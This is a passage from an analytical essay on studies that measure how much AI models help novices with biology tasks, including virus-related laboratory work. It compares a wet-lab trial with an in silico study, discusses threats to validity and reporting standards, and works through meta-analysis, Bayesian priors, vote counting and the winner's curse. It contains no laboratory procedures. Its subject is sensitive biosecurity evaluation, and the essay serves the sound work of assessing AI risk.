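The ratio falls only if the internet group catches up, at least partly, with the AI group. With eight weeks to search, the internet group may also find correct instructions. If 80% of them do, compared with 90% of the AI group, the ratio is only about 1.1. Participants in the laboratory could also learn from a failed attempt that something was wrong and try again, whereas those in the in silico study had to commit to a final answer.

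Alternatively, the models' advice may have been wrong on points the written tests did not cover, or the novices may have needed a kind of help that is hard to give in text.

The laboratory trial provides some evidence for each of these explanations. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier, as one would expect if AI mainly saves time. But it requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group, and on the molecular cloning task the models often gave wrong answers. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone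 do them.

The participants' backgrounds could widen or narrow the gap. Biology students may need less explanation from a model, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university-level training may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no evidence that previous biology experience changed the effect of AI on cell culture (p = 0.27), though a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

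The way participants were assigned is a less likely explanation. The people who took the written tests answered some questions with AI and some without, so they served as their own comparison group. Something they learned from a model on one question might have helped them on a later question without AI, but that would have made the measured effect smaller.

The two studies differed in the outcome measured, the time allowed, the participants and their training. Any of these differences, alone or in combination, could explain the gap between the results, and with only two results to compare, no statistical method can separate them. A new study could help separate them by having the same novices take the written tests and do the laboratory tasks, with access to AI randomly assigned for each. Because their background and training would be the same in both settings, a fourfold effect on the tests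 and little effect in the laboratory would point to the tasks themselves or the time allowed. Varying the time as well would help to distinguish between those two.

### What models can do and what users get from them

In the in silico study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. This difference between what a model can do and what its users get out of it is called an elicitation gap.

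A novice who had copied the best model's answers on the molecular biology test would have nearly doubled the novices' average score. But participants had several models and no way of knowing which was best. About half expressed uncertainty when the models' answers differed, and 83% tried to verify the models' output. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. A novice who lacks the knowledge to check a model's work well may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

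The gap did not appear on every test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. On the human pathogen test, the novices' average was almost the same as the models' average.

An uplift estimate depends on the users as well as the model. Two studies that use the same models and questions could still get results that differ by a factor of two, because one recruited people who trusted the models more or were better at questioning them.

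For laboratory work, the gap is harder to measure because a language model cannot do the work alone. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that it was unclear whether a novice could use the model's answers to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, although many laboratory problems are visible.

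Participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues take as evidence against a simple link between use and success. This evidence is weak because nobody assigned participants to use the models more or less. Those who were stuck may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The team accepts that benchmarks may overstate how much models help novices and that its own trial may understate what skilled users could achieve. It says it cannot tell how much each contributes to the difference in results.

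### Nine threats to validity

Flaws in design or execution can also make results differ. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026; RCTs are randomized controlled trials) reports on interviews with 16 practitioners who had run uplift studies or were running one in summer 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, six on biology and the others in fields such as cybersecurity, software engineering and medicine.

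The team grouped the problems practitioners described into nine challenges and recorded which type of validity each one threatens. Internal validity means the difference between the groups comes from AI access. Construct validity means the task, the groups and the measurements represent what the researchers wanted to study. External validity means the result holds for other people, models and settings.

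The team also rated how specific each challenge is to language models. In the table, "familiar" means researchers in other fields face the same problem and the standard remedies still mostly work. "Harder" means the problem is known but standard remedies fall short, and "new" means it has little or no precedent. The last column shows how each challenge applies to the two studies.

| Challenge | Validity threatened | Specific to language models? | In the two studies |
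|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks cover only some of the ways to cause harm | Construct | Familiar | The laboratory trial left out obtaining materials, and the in silico study left out all physical work |
| Choosing a suitable control condition | Construct | Harder | Both compared AI with an internet stripped of AI tools |
| Recruiting the relevant people | External | Familiar | Volunteers stood in for attackers |
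| Users' skill with AI varies and grows | Internal, external | Harder | Some participants had much more practice than others |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | New | New models arrived during both |
| AI use spreads to the control group | Internal | Harder | Four laboratory controls admitted to it |
| Participants' expectations affect results | Internal, external | Harder | Participants knew whether they had AI |
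| Incomplete documentation | External | Familiar | An odds ratio appeared in an abstract as "times more accurate" |
| Applying results to other models and times | External | Familiar | Both tested models from mid-2025 |

Only one of the nine challenges is new. A developer can update a language model halfway through a trial without telling the researchers, whereas a drug's composition stays the same. One practitioner described a model that kept the same name but began to refuse many more requests.

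Reflection could limit the effect of expectations by hiding the models' identities behind aliases, because both of its groups had a model. Studies that compare AI plus the internet with the internet alone cannot do this, because participants know whether they have a model.

The ratings are judgements, and Paskov and colleagues present them as aids to interpretation. Only one of the 16 practitioners worked at an AI company, and two members of the team also worked on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The team left out statistical validity, which includes whether a study is large enough, because the practitioners raised other concerns. That omission is serious when comparing these two conflicting studies, because a reader could work through all nine challenges without noticing that the laboratory result depends on nine people.

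### How careful studies drift apart

A study repeated a year later can produce a different result even if no one makes a mistake. The models will have changed, more people in the control group may use AI against the rules, and people will probably be better at using it.

The models available to participants can change during a study. If everyone in the AI group gets a new model at the same time, the comparison between the groups remains fair, but the result is an average over several models. If only some participants get it, members of the AI group no longer receive the same treatment. In the laboratory trial, GPT-5 arrived on 7 August 2025, six weeks into an eight-week study, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before the end, so neither had long to affect the results. In the in silico study, Claude Opus 4 arrived halfway through data collection, but only 11% of participants used it, and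 Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect on the results.

Models also continue to improve after a study is run. According to Hindustan Times, four new frontier models with better biological capabilities came out in the six months before the laboratory results were published. The newest models scored 55% to 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test on their own, compared with about 28% for the novices in the in silico study. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the laboratory trial, plans a follow-up later in 2026.

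Control groups are harder to keep free of AI than they used to be. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, and participants worked only during supervised hours, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of AI on their own platform but could not see what people did elsewhere. They argue that participants had little reason to cheat, because most of those who took the written tests worked on site for an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. The lack of a bonus may also have reduced effort in both groups.

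Together, these changes can lower the measured ratio even when AI helps novices more, as in this invented example. Suppose two studies follow the same protocol a year apart. In the first, 5% of novices succeed without AI and 17% with it, a ratio of 3.4. By the second, novices are better at using AI, and 25% succeed with it. Still only 5% would succeed without it, so the true ratio is 5. But one in five people in the control group secretly uses AI and gets the full benefit, which raises the control group's success rate to 9% and lowers the measured ratio to 2.8.

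Because users get better at working with AI, it is also unclear whether a study should measure how well they can use it today or how well they will use it a few years after a model's release. A practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse the two. Testing ordinary novices measures what users can do today, while training participants intensively comes closer to measuring what users will be able to do later and will probably produce a larger estimate from the same model.

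### What researchers need to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the developer built and scored the test, how testers elicited the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. For example, a developer should state the exact model version, the safeguards active during testing and how it recruited the people it compared with the model. A report earns full, half or no credit on each criterion. The score measures only the quality of the report, so a badly designed test can score well if the developer describes it fully.

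The authors of STREAM include two people who worked on the in silico study and one who worked on the laboratory trial. They wrote the first version for benchmarks and warn that meeting it is not sufficient for an uplift study. To diagnose a conflict between uplift studies, a reader also needs to know:

- how many people were in each group and how many succeeded
- how the researchers assigned people to groups
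- what the control group could use, and whether anyone broke the rules
- how much time and training each group had
- how many people dropped out, and how the analysis treated them

The counts are the most useful item because anyone can use them to calculate a difference, a risk ratio, an odds ratio and an approximate interval. For example, nobody could convert Zhang and colleagues' odds ratio into a risk ratio without success rates.

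Developers' reports often give less detail than this. One practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that model cards often don't make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise. Gupta and colleagues' survey of earlier uplift studies lists an Anthropic wet-lab trial with eight participants. They found no reported statistical analysis for it, only the conclusion that there was no evidence of uplift, which is compatible with almost any effect in a trial that small.

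Governments also publish headline results from internal work. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. A ratio of almost five implies that at most about a fifth of the internet group succeeded, but we can't tell from it how many people took part or how wide the interval is. The institute also concluded that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a language model. The same would be true of Hong and colleagues' trial, where four participants with AI completed the core tasks, even though their finding sounds like the opposite. Five participants without AI also completed those tasks, which a statement about the AI group alone leaves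 out.

Some details have to stay secret because they could help an attacker. STREAM allows developers to leave these out of the public report if they give them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the report that it has seen them. This is a sensible compromise for a single study, but it is less helpful when two studies conflict, because the secret parts are often the task and the marking scheme, which readers need to judge whether the studies measured the same thing. One body would have to see both studies in full and say publicly whether they are comparable. Security is a poor reason to omit the number of participants, the time allowed or the success rates.

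Some studies are also never published. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for security or commercial reasons. Outsiders don't know whether unpublished studies found high or low uplift. A government may withhold an alarming result, and a company may withhold a high result that would delay a product or a low one that would make its safety precautions look unnecessary.

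Selective publication can exaggerate an effect even if every published study is sound. Suppose AI doubles the success rate from 5% to 10%, and many teams each run a study with 100 people per group. When five people succeed without AI, at least 13 must succeed with it for the result to be statistically significant, so the ratio must be at least 2.6. If only significant results are published, a true doubling will usually look larger than it is. A team that publishes an accurate ratio of 2 will seem to contradict the literature.

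### Which verdict fits

The laboratory trial and the in silico study most likely differ because they measured different things. The trial tested whether people could finish weeks of laboratory work, while the in silico study tested whether they could answer difficult questions in hours. AI could have a small effect on the first and a large effect on the second, and chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The data don't show which difference between the tasks caused it. The most popular explanation is that one task was physical and the other digital. That may be right, but the difference in time allowed fits the results about as well.

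The data are also insufficient to show whether the laboratory trial conflicts with the earlier pilot at Los Alamos. First attempts in the pilot give an odds ratio of 6, compared with 0.78 in the trial. But the pilot had only ten people, so a gap this wide would arise by chance about one time in five even if both studies had measured the same effect.

The UK institute's nearly fivefold result looks harder to reconcile with the in silico study's 13-hour virology design task, on which AI gave no measurable benefit. Both involved non-experts doing written work on virology. But Zhang and colleagues gave all participants the key scientific paper, so their control group had the internet plus the most important source, while the institute's had only the internet. If much of AI's benefit comes from finding the right source, both results could be correct. Confirming this would require the institute's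 tasks, marking scheme and success rates.

None of the published studies clearly contradict each other, but this is only limited reassurance. Two studies can contradict each other only if they estimate the same quantity, and no two independent teams have yet run studies that do.

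## Averaging the estimates

A meta-analysis takes a weighted average of studies' results, with more weight on the more precise studies. It is standard in medicine, where ten small trials of a drug may each be inconclusive but together show whether it works. Uplift studies are small too, which is a reason to average them, but no two independent teams have estimated the same quantity. Readers would not know what the average measured, so it would be of little use to them.

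To illustrate the method, we can average Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) for a "typical" laboratory task with Zhang and colleagues' estimate of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) for in silico tasks. The result is not a serious estimate of uplift, because the outcomes differ. Also, 1.42 is a risk ratio with a credible interval, while 4.16 is an odds ratio with a confidence interval.

### The calculation step by step

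Ratios don't average well as they stand. A doubling and a halving should cancel out, but the average of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. Their logarithms do cancel, so the analyst first converts each ratio to its natural logarithm, y. On this scale a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, which gives the standard error:

s = (ln(upper limit) − ln(lower limit)) / 3.92

Each study's weight is 1/s², so halving the standard error quadruples the weight.

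| Study | Ratio | y | s | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | 1.42 | 0.351 | 0.323 | 9.6 | 37% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.16 | 1.426 | 0.245 | 16.7 | 63% |

The fixed-effect mean assumes that both studies estimate one true effect and differ only by chance:

mean = (9.6 × 0.351 + 16.7 × 1.426) / (9.6 + 16.7) = 1.03

Its standard error is 1/√26.3, or 0.195. Converted back from logarithms, the average is 2.8, with an interval of 1.9 to 4.1.

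This procedure compares the groups within each study before combining the results. Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, points out that this preserves randomization. Pooling the participants from all the studies and comparing those with AI to those without it would not preserve randomization, because doing so would mix the effect of AI with differences between the studies.

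Next, the analyst checks whether the results differ by more than chance would explain. The statistic Q is the weighted sum of the studies' squared distances from the mean. If there were no real differences between k studies, Q would average k − 1. Here it is 7.0 instead of 1, and a value that high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The earlier comparison of the two studies gave about 2% because it used the laboratory trial's main result, which is much less precise than the typical-task estimate.

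With few studies, Q often misses real differences between them. JBI, an Australian organization for evidence-based healthcare, advises interpreting Q very cautiously with fewer than 20 studies, and warns that heterogeneity may be present even when Q is not significant.

A related statistic, I², is roughly the share of the variation between estimates that reflects real differences rather than chance:

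I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q = 6.0 / 7.0 = 86%

I² rises with the size of the studies as well as with the distance between the true effects, so a high I² doesn't by itself show that the effects are far apart, though people often read it that way. If both teams had tested ten times as many people and found the same two ratios, I² would have been 99%.

The size of the differences is measured by the between-study variance, τ² (tau squared). The most common estimate is:

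τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σw − Σw²/Σw)

where w stands for the weights and Σ for a sum over the studies. For these two studies it comes to 0.50, so τ, the standard deviation of the true effects on the logarithmic scale, is about 0.70. If the true effects follow a normal distribution on that scale, 95% of them would lie within a factor of four of the centre. That is a lot to infer from a single gap between two numbers.

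A random-effects model adds the between-study variance, τ², to each study's own variance, s², so the weights become 1/(s² + τ²). Because τ² makes up most of each total, the weights are nearly equal, at 48% and 52%. The random-effects mean is 2.5, with an interval of 0.9 to 7.1. Unlike the fixed-effect interval, this one includes the possibility of no effect.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the usual formula treats τ² as known. The Hartung-Knapp method allows for the uncertainty about it in two ways. It calculates the standard error from how far the studies actually lie from their mean, and it replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier that depends on the number of studies:

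SE² = Σw(y − mean)² / ((k − 1) × Σw), using the random-effects weights and mean

interval = mean ± t × SE

In this example the standard error is still 0.54, so the whole change comes from the multiplier t. With two studies, t is 12.7 and the interval runs from roughly 0.003 to 2,300. The interval is so wide because two studies contain almost no information about how much uplift varies, so its upper end is not evidence that AI might multiply success by two thousand.

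A prediction interval estimates where the true effect in a new study of this kind would probably lie. It is calculated as mean ± t × √(τ² + SE²), which combines the spread of the true effects (τ) with the uncertainty about their mean (SE). *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter by Deeks, Higgins and colleagues in Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, recommends it for showing how much effects vary between studies. The traditional version uses a t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, where k is the number of studies, so it cannot be calculated from only two studies.

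### Small changes to the inputs

The laboratory trial's main result, for completing all three core tasks, was 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) rather than 1.42. Both intervals end at 2.62 by coincidence. Replacing 1.42 with 0.79 raises the fixed-effect mean from 2.8 to 3.3, even though it changes the laboratory result from a modest benefit to a slight disadvantage.

Replacing the typical-task estimate with the main result raises the fixed-effect average but lowers the random-effects mean, although the same 153 people produced both laboratory figures. The main result has nearly twice the standard error, so its weight in the fixed-effect average is 14% instead of 37%, and that average moves towards 4.16. The random-effects mean falls from 2.5 to 2.0 because the wider gap between the estimates raises the between-study variance, τ². This keeps the weights fairly even, so the lower estimate still pulls the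 mean down substantially.

Adding the Los Alamos pilot, with its first-attempt ratio of 3, has an even odder effect.

| Ratios averaged | I² | Fixed-effect mean | Random-effects mean | Hartung-Knapp interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 and 4.16 | 86% | 2.8 (1.9 to 4.1) | 2.5 (0.9 to 7.1) | 0.003 to 2,300 |
| 0.79 and 4.16 | 84% | 3.3 (2.1 to 5.2) | 2.0 (0.4 to 10) | 0.00006 to 71,000 |
| 1.42, 4.16 and 3.0 | 72% | 2.8 (1.9 to 4.1) | 2.6 (1.1 to 6.0) | 0.6 to 12 |

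Adding the ten-person pilot leaves the fixed-effect result unchanged, since the pilot gets only 4% of the weight. But the ordinary random-effects interval now excludes 1, and the upper end of the Hartung-Knapp interval drops from 2,300 to 12. The pilot provides hardly any evidence about the size of the effect. Both intervals narrow because its ratio happens to fall between the other two, and the Hartung-Knapp interval narrows further because adding a third study of any size reduces the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3. A prediction interval can now be calculated, but it runs from about 0.0002 to 34,000.

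In the random-effects average, the pilot's share of the weight rises from 4% to 15%. According to Cochrane training material (2022), a random-effects model gives relatively more weight to smaller studies, and the two models give different averages when results are related to study size. If selective publication inflates the results of small uplift studies, a random-effects average will exaggerate uplift more than a fixed-effect one.

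All these calculations are also rough because successes were so rare. The standard error of a log ratio is unreliable when a group has one success, and the ratio cannot be calculated when a group has none. Deeks and colleagues note that the Peto method has been less biased and more powerful for rare events. It uses the difference between the number of successes in the AI group and the number expected if AI had no effect, so it still works when one group has no successes. It does not help when nobody succeeds in either group, as happened on one of the coding tasks in the in silico study.

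Mixing an odds ratio with a risk ratio has little effect on the average here. If 5% of answers are correct without AI, an odds ratio of 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.6 (2.4 to 5.3), slightly above the 3.4 obtained from the rounded success rates. Using this risk ratio instead of the odds ratio leaves the fixed-effect mean at 2.8 and lowers the random-effects mean from 2.5 to 2.3. If the baseline were 50%, the same odds ratio would correspond to a risk ratio of only 1.6, and mixing the measures would make the average meaningless.

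### What would the average describe?

Suppose an official reads that AI raises novices' chance of success by a factor of 2.5. This figure averages an estimate for laboratory work with one for mostly written questions, so it doesn't describe the effect for any actor, model or task in either study. It would also have been different if either team had recruited more people, even if AI's effects were the same.

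Both estimates in the example are also averages themselves. In the in silico study, AI users' scores ranged from 0.9 times the internet group's score on the long virology task to 5.4 times on the Virology Capabilities Test. That range is wider than the gap between the two estimates.

Averaging dissimilar studies can be useful even if the mean matches no individual study. An insurer, for example, can set premiums using the average claim although few claims are that size. A random-effects model treats the studies as a sample from a population of possible studies and estimates the mean of that population. If a government wants to know how much AI helps novices across biology tasks in general, an average over many kinds of task is a better guide than a precise result for one.

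Averaging requires a defined population of tasks and studies that represent it reasonably well. The weights should also reflect how common or important each kind of task is. The two studies meet none of these conditions. Cost, safety and the availability of tests influenced which tasks were chosen, and the weights reflect how many people took part and how often they succeeded.

A mean over tasks may also be the wrong calculation for security purposes. An attacker would have to succeed at planning and then at laboratory work, so the chances of success multiply. If AI raised the chance of success by a factor of 3.4 in planning and 1.42 in laboratory work, and the two stages were independent, it would raise the chance of completing both by a factor of 4.8, about twice the average of 2.5. The product is also flawed, because neither study measured a full stage of an attack, but it at least reflects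 an attacker's need to complete both stages.

Cochrane's handbook allows reviewers to pool studies that are not identical. It advises them to choose which studies to pool by comparing each study's PICO (population, intervention, comparator and outcome) with the PICO of the question the average is meant to answer. They should plan these comparisons in the protocol, before they summarize the studies. The four items correspond closely to the parts of an estimand, with the outcome covering both the task and what counts as success.

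The two studies roughly match on the first three: novices, mid-2025 models and the internet. Their outcomes don't match if the question is "does AI help novices complete laboratory work?", but could if it is "does AI help novices with biology tasks?". The second question is legitimate, but nobody uses it to set a safety threshold. A reviewer who chose it after seeing the low laboratory result could also be suspected of choosing it because of the answer it gives.

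Most other uplift studies could not be included in this average because OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Reflection graded plans or answers instead of counting successes. Meta-analysts can convert different grading scales to a common scale by dividing each difference by the standard deviation of the scores. That requires the standard deviations, and the result is hard to relate to a threshold because an improvement of half a standard deviation in plan quality could mean many more workable plans or no additional ones. Cochrane advises reviewers to consider other methods when studies use different effect measures or report incomplete statistics.

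Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced two ratios, 2.53 and 1.70. If both models were compared with the same internet group, entering the ratios separately in an average would count that group twice. Cochrane warns against this double counting in its synthesis standards because it makes an average look more precise than it is.

With enough studies, an analyst could use meta-regression to estimate how uplift changes with the type of task, the participants' training or the date of the model, instead of estimating a single average. But Deeks and colleagues say that most Cochrane reviews, in a field with far more trials, have too few studies to investigate the causes of heterogeneity reliably. Three uplift studies with usable ratios are far too few for meta-regression.

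### Priors when studies are few

A Bayesian analysis can avoid an interval as wide as 0.003 to 2,300. The analyst sets a prior for τ, which expresses how much the true effects are likely to vary. A common choice is a half-normal prior, the right-hand half of a bell curve centred on zero. With a scale of 0.5, it gives a 68% probability that τ is below 0.5 and about a 5% chance that it is above 1.

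This prior, applied to 1.42 and 4.16 with no prior preference about the mean, gives an average of about 2.5 and a 95% credible interval of 0.9 to 6.5. The interval looks far more reasonable than the Hartung-Knapp interval, but it depends heavily on the scale the analyst chooses for the prior. A scale of 1, which allows for greater differences between studies, leaves the average near 2.5 but widens the interval to 0.5 to 11.5 and raises the median estimate of τ from about 0.5 to 0.8.

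In medicine, analysts can base such a prior on thousands of past meta-analyses, which show how much treatment effects usually vary between trials. Uplift research has no such record. The benefit of AI seems likely to vary more between a multiple-choice test and eight weeks in a laboratory than a drug's benefit varies between hospitals, so a prior borrowed from medicine would probably understate the variation between uplift studies.

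Using a prior for τ is still better than using the ordinary random-effects interval, which is calculated as if τ were known. A prior also makes the assumption about τ explicit, so a critic can replace it. Anyone who publishes an average of two or three uplift studies should show the results for several priors. If the decision depends on which prior is used, more analysis of the same studies won't settle it.

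### Averaging the tasks within one trial

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a better setting for averaging. Its five tasks had the same participants, models and comparator, and random assignment covered all of them. The outcome was always success at a piece of laboratory work. The tasks still differed a great deal in difficulty, so the team used a hierarchical model, which does for tasks roughly what a random-effects meta-analysis does for studies. In simplified form:

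log odds of success = difficulty of the task + effect of AI on that task + skill of the participant

The model assumes that the five effects of AI come from a common normal distribution, which lets the effects differ while using data from all the tasks to estimate each one. The skill term accounts for the same person attempting several tasks. Without it, the analysis would treat five results from one able participant as if they came from five unrelated people.

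The "typical task" estimate of 1.42 is a prediction from this model, not the average of the five observed ratios. The team simulated new participants attempting a new task from the same distribution, with and without AI, and calculated the ratio of their success rates. The estimate's interval is therefore closer to a prediction interval than to an interval for a mean.

A simple precision-weighted average of the five observed risk ratios is much lower, at 1.11 (0.98 to 1.27). The two easiest tasks, cell culture and measuring small volumes accurately, receive 91% of the weight. About 78% of the internet group succeeded at the measuring task, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.29. Many successes make a ratio more precise, but a high baseline also limits how large it can be. Weighting by precision therefore favours the tasks on which AI had the least room to help.

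When converted to odds ratios, which have no ceiling, the same five results average 1.40 (0.97 to 2.03). Both intervals are somewhat too narrow because they don't account for the same people doing every task. The hierarchical model addresses both the ceiling and the repeated participants by working with odds and allowing for individual skill.

This average is sounder than one across studies, but it has weaknesses. Hong and colleagues compared four versions of the model by how well each predicted results left out of the fitting. Including participants' skill improved the score by more than 50 points. Linking the tasks through a common distribution improved the score by only about 2 points, too little to favour linking them over analysing them separately. The case for linking them therefore depends mainly on the judgement that the tasks are similar.

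The tasks were not independent either. Participants could choose which ones to attempt, but they had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production. If AI helped with cell culture, it also let more people attempt virus production. The RNA task opened only at session 23 of 39. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these influences from the effect of AI on a single task.

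A "typical task" is also typical only of the study's five tasks, which were chosen to represent one workflow, not sampled from all laboratory work. The estimate of 1.42 could reasonably guide expectations for a sixth task of similar difficulty in the same laboratory. It is at best a starting point for estimating uplift for a trained biologist, from a 2026 model or in a complete attack.

### Counting significant results

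Reviewers who can't average studies sometimes count how many found a significant effect and how many didn't. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), another chapter of Cochrane's handbook, calls this kind of vote counting "unacceptable".

Counting how many studies found a significant effect can mislead when the studies are underpowered. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If AI does double the odds and ten teams each run a trial like theirs, on average between three and four will find a significant effect. The chance that a majority do is only about 11%, so a vote count will usually go against AI having an effect.

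More trials make the problem worse. With a hundred, the chance that most are statistically significant falls to about 0.1%, so the reviewer is almost certain to reach the wrong answer. Averaging the first ten trials would have detected the effect about 98% of the time.

A summary table can easily make an inconclusive trial look like evidence of no effect. The main table in a May 2026 narrative review of eleven uplift trials uses an upward arrow for a positive effect, a dash for no effect and an asterisk for statistical significance. The in silico study and Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial have an arrow with an asterisk, the Los Alamos pilot has only an arrow, and RAND's study has a dash. The table doesn't show how large any effect was, or that the pilot had ten participants and RAND compared 15 teams. The dash suggests that RAND found evidence of no effect, but its study was too small to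 show that.

The reviewer also makes errors in describing the laboratory trial. He or she writes that neither group completed all the core tasks, although nine people did, and gives 1.42 as the improvement across all the tasks, when it is a prediction for a new one. The reviewer also calls the gain in cell culture significant. It was significant for the time taken and for the success rate among people who attended nearly every session, but not for the success rate among all participants.

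The reviewer concludes from this trial and the pilot that any uplift for novices in the laboratory is too small to be dangerous. But neither study can rule out a doubling, and nobody has established how much uplift would be dangerous.

Comparing the statistical significance of results across subgroups leads to a similar error. Cochrane's standards describe the practice as potentially "very misleading" and require a direct test of the difference. In the laboratory trial's internet group, people with higher scores on a non-verbal reasoning test were significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture (odds ratio 1.95 for each standard deviation, p = 0.020). In the AI group, the relationship was not significant (odds ratio 1.84, p = 0.075). The two odds ratios are nearly the same, and a direct test found no evidence of a difference between them (p = 0.90), so the difference in significance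 is not evidence that AI makes reasoning ability matter less.

Counting the results that favour AI, instead of those that are statistically significant, avoids the problem of low power, but it ignores the size of the effects and works only if the results are independent. In the laboratory trial, the share of participants who reached a step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 recorded steps. If the steps were independent and AI had no effect, a result at least that favourable would occur about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps were not independent, because the same people produced all 22 results and anyone who reached a late step had usually passed the earlier ones. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the furthest step each participant reached on a task as one result. They estimated the probability that AI helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the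 task.

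## Selecting a study, or parts of several studies

Readers can select a study, or parts of several, instead of averaging the estimates. Some rely on the study they consider best, and others use the highest estimate as a precaution. Some quote one outcome from a study, and others build a new estimate from numbers in several studies. All four practices can be reasonable, but readers usually choose after seeing the results, and the choice can determine the answer.

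### Relying on the best study

In *Best-Evidence Synthesis*, Slavin (1986) proposed a careful version of the first practice for education research. The reviewer states and defends criteria for including studies. Studies must be relevant to the question and methodologically adequate, and the reviewer values both internal and external validity. The reviewer also describes examples of excluded studies and reports effect sizes alongside a full discussion of each study.

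Suppose a reviewer of uplift research includes only studies that randomly assigned at least 50 people to each group, had a group without AI, and reported how many people succeeded. Of the main studies, only the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues qualifies. The reviewer then has one result instead of a dozen conflicting ones, and it depends on nine people who completed the core tasks.

Education researchers have faced the same problem. According to the Texas Center for Learning Disabilities' *Determining "Best Available Evidence"* (2016), Stockard and Wood objected that the quality thresholds of the What Works Clearinghouse, a US government reviewer of education research, often leave few studies and small samples. The alternative is to include as many relevant studies as possible, rate their quality and check whether the ratings explain the differences in results. That works with fifty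 studies, but the ratings could not explain much across a dozen uplift studies that differ in almost everything. Slavin's close discussion of a few studies therefore suits this field better.

Other criteria are just as defensible but lead to different studies. A reviewer who wants the most participants would choose Amazon's study, which gives no overall effect size. A reviewer who wants the narrowest interval would choose the in silico study by Zhang and colleagues, which found an odds ratio of 4.16. A reviewer who wants a named 2026 model compared with the internet would choose Anthropic's Mythos Preview trial, where average scores were about 1.7 times as high with AI.

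Fixing the criteria in advance would prevent a reviewer from picking the ones that give a welcome answer. But Slavin later explained that reviewers should find all the literature before they set criteria, and then organize it carefully, because they need to know the evidence to judge it. This is sensible, though it gives up some protection against bias. In uplift research that protection is weak anyway, because anyone qualified to write the criteria already knows the results. A reviewer can still show how the conclusion would change under two or three other sets of criteria.

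Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, argues in a post for METR that randomized trial results may be "first among equals" but cannot be the only basis for assessing risk. His trial tested one route to harm, novices doing laboratory work. It also measured a model's capability and its users' skill together, so it may underestimate what people could do after more practice, or after other developers spend months building tools around the model.

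Righetti considers the trial very informative partly because its result surprised people. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it, and he reports that several people have since lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. A modest reduction seems right. Nine people finished, four with AI and five without. Given nine finishers, that split is about three times as likely if AI has no effect as if the forecasters' ratio of 2.25 is correct. Someone who had thought the two equally likely should now put about 75% on no effect and 25% on the forecast, which is a substantial change but leaves plenty of room for other evidence.

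### Taking the highest estimate

The highest of several estimates is usually too high, even if every study is sound. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Some readers still prefer the highest credible estimate because missing a dangerous model could be much worse than a false alarm.

Suppose AI exactly doubles the success rate, and ten teams each estimate the ratio with a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. That is a realistic figure, since the laboratory trial's standard error is about 0.3 for its typical-task estimate and 0.6 for its main result. The highest of the ten estimates is below a given value only if all ten are. For that to happen half the time, each study must have a 0.5^(1/10) = 93.3% chance of being below the value, which puts it 1.5 standard errors above the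 truth:

ln 2 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.44, and e^1.44 = 4.2

Half the time, then, the highest estimate will be above 4.2, although AI only doubles success. The same calculation for other numbers of studies gives:

| Number of studies | Median highest estimate if the true ratio is 2 | Median highest estimate if AI has no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
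| 20 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

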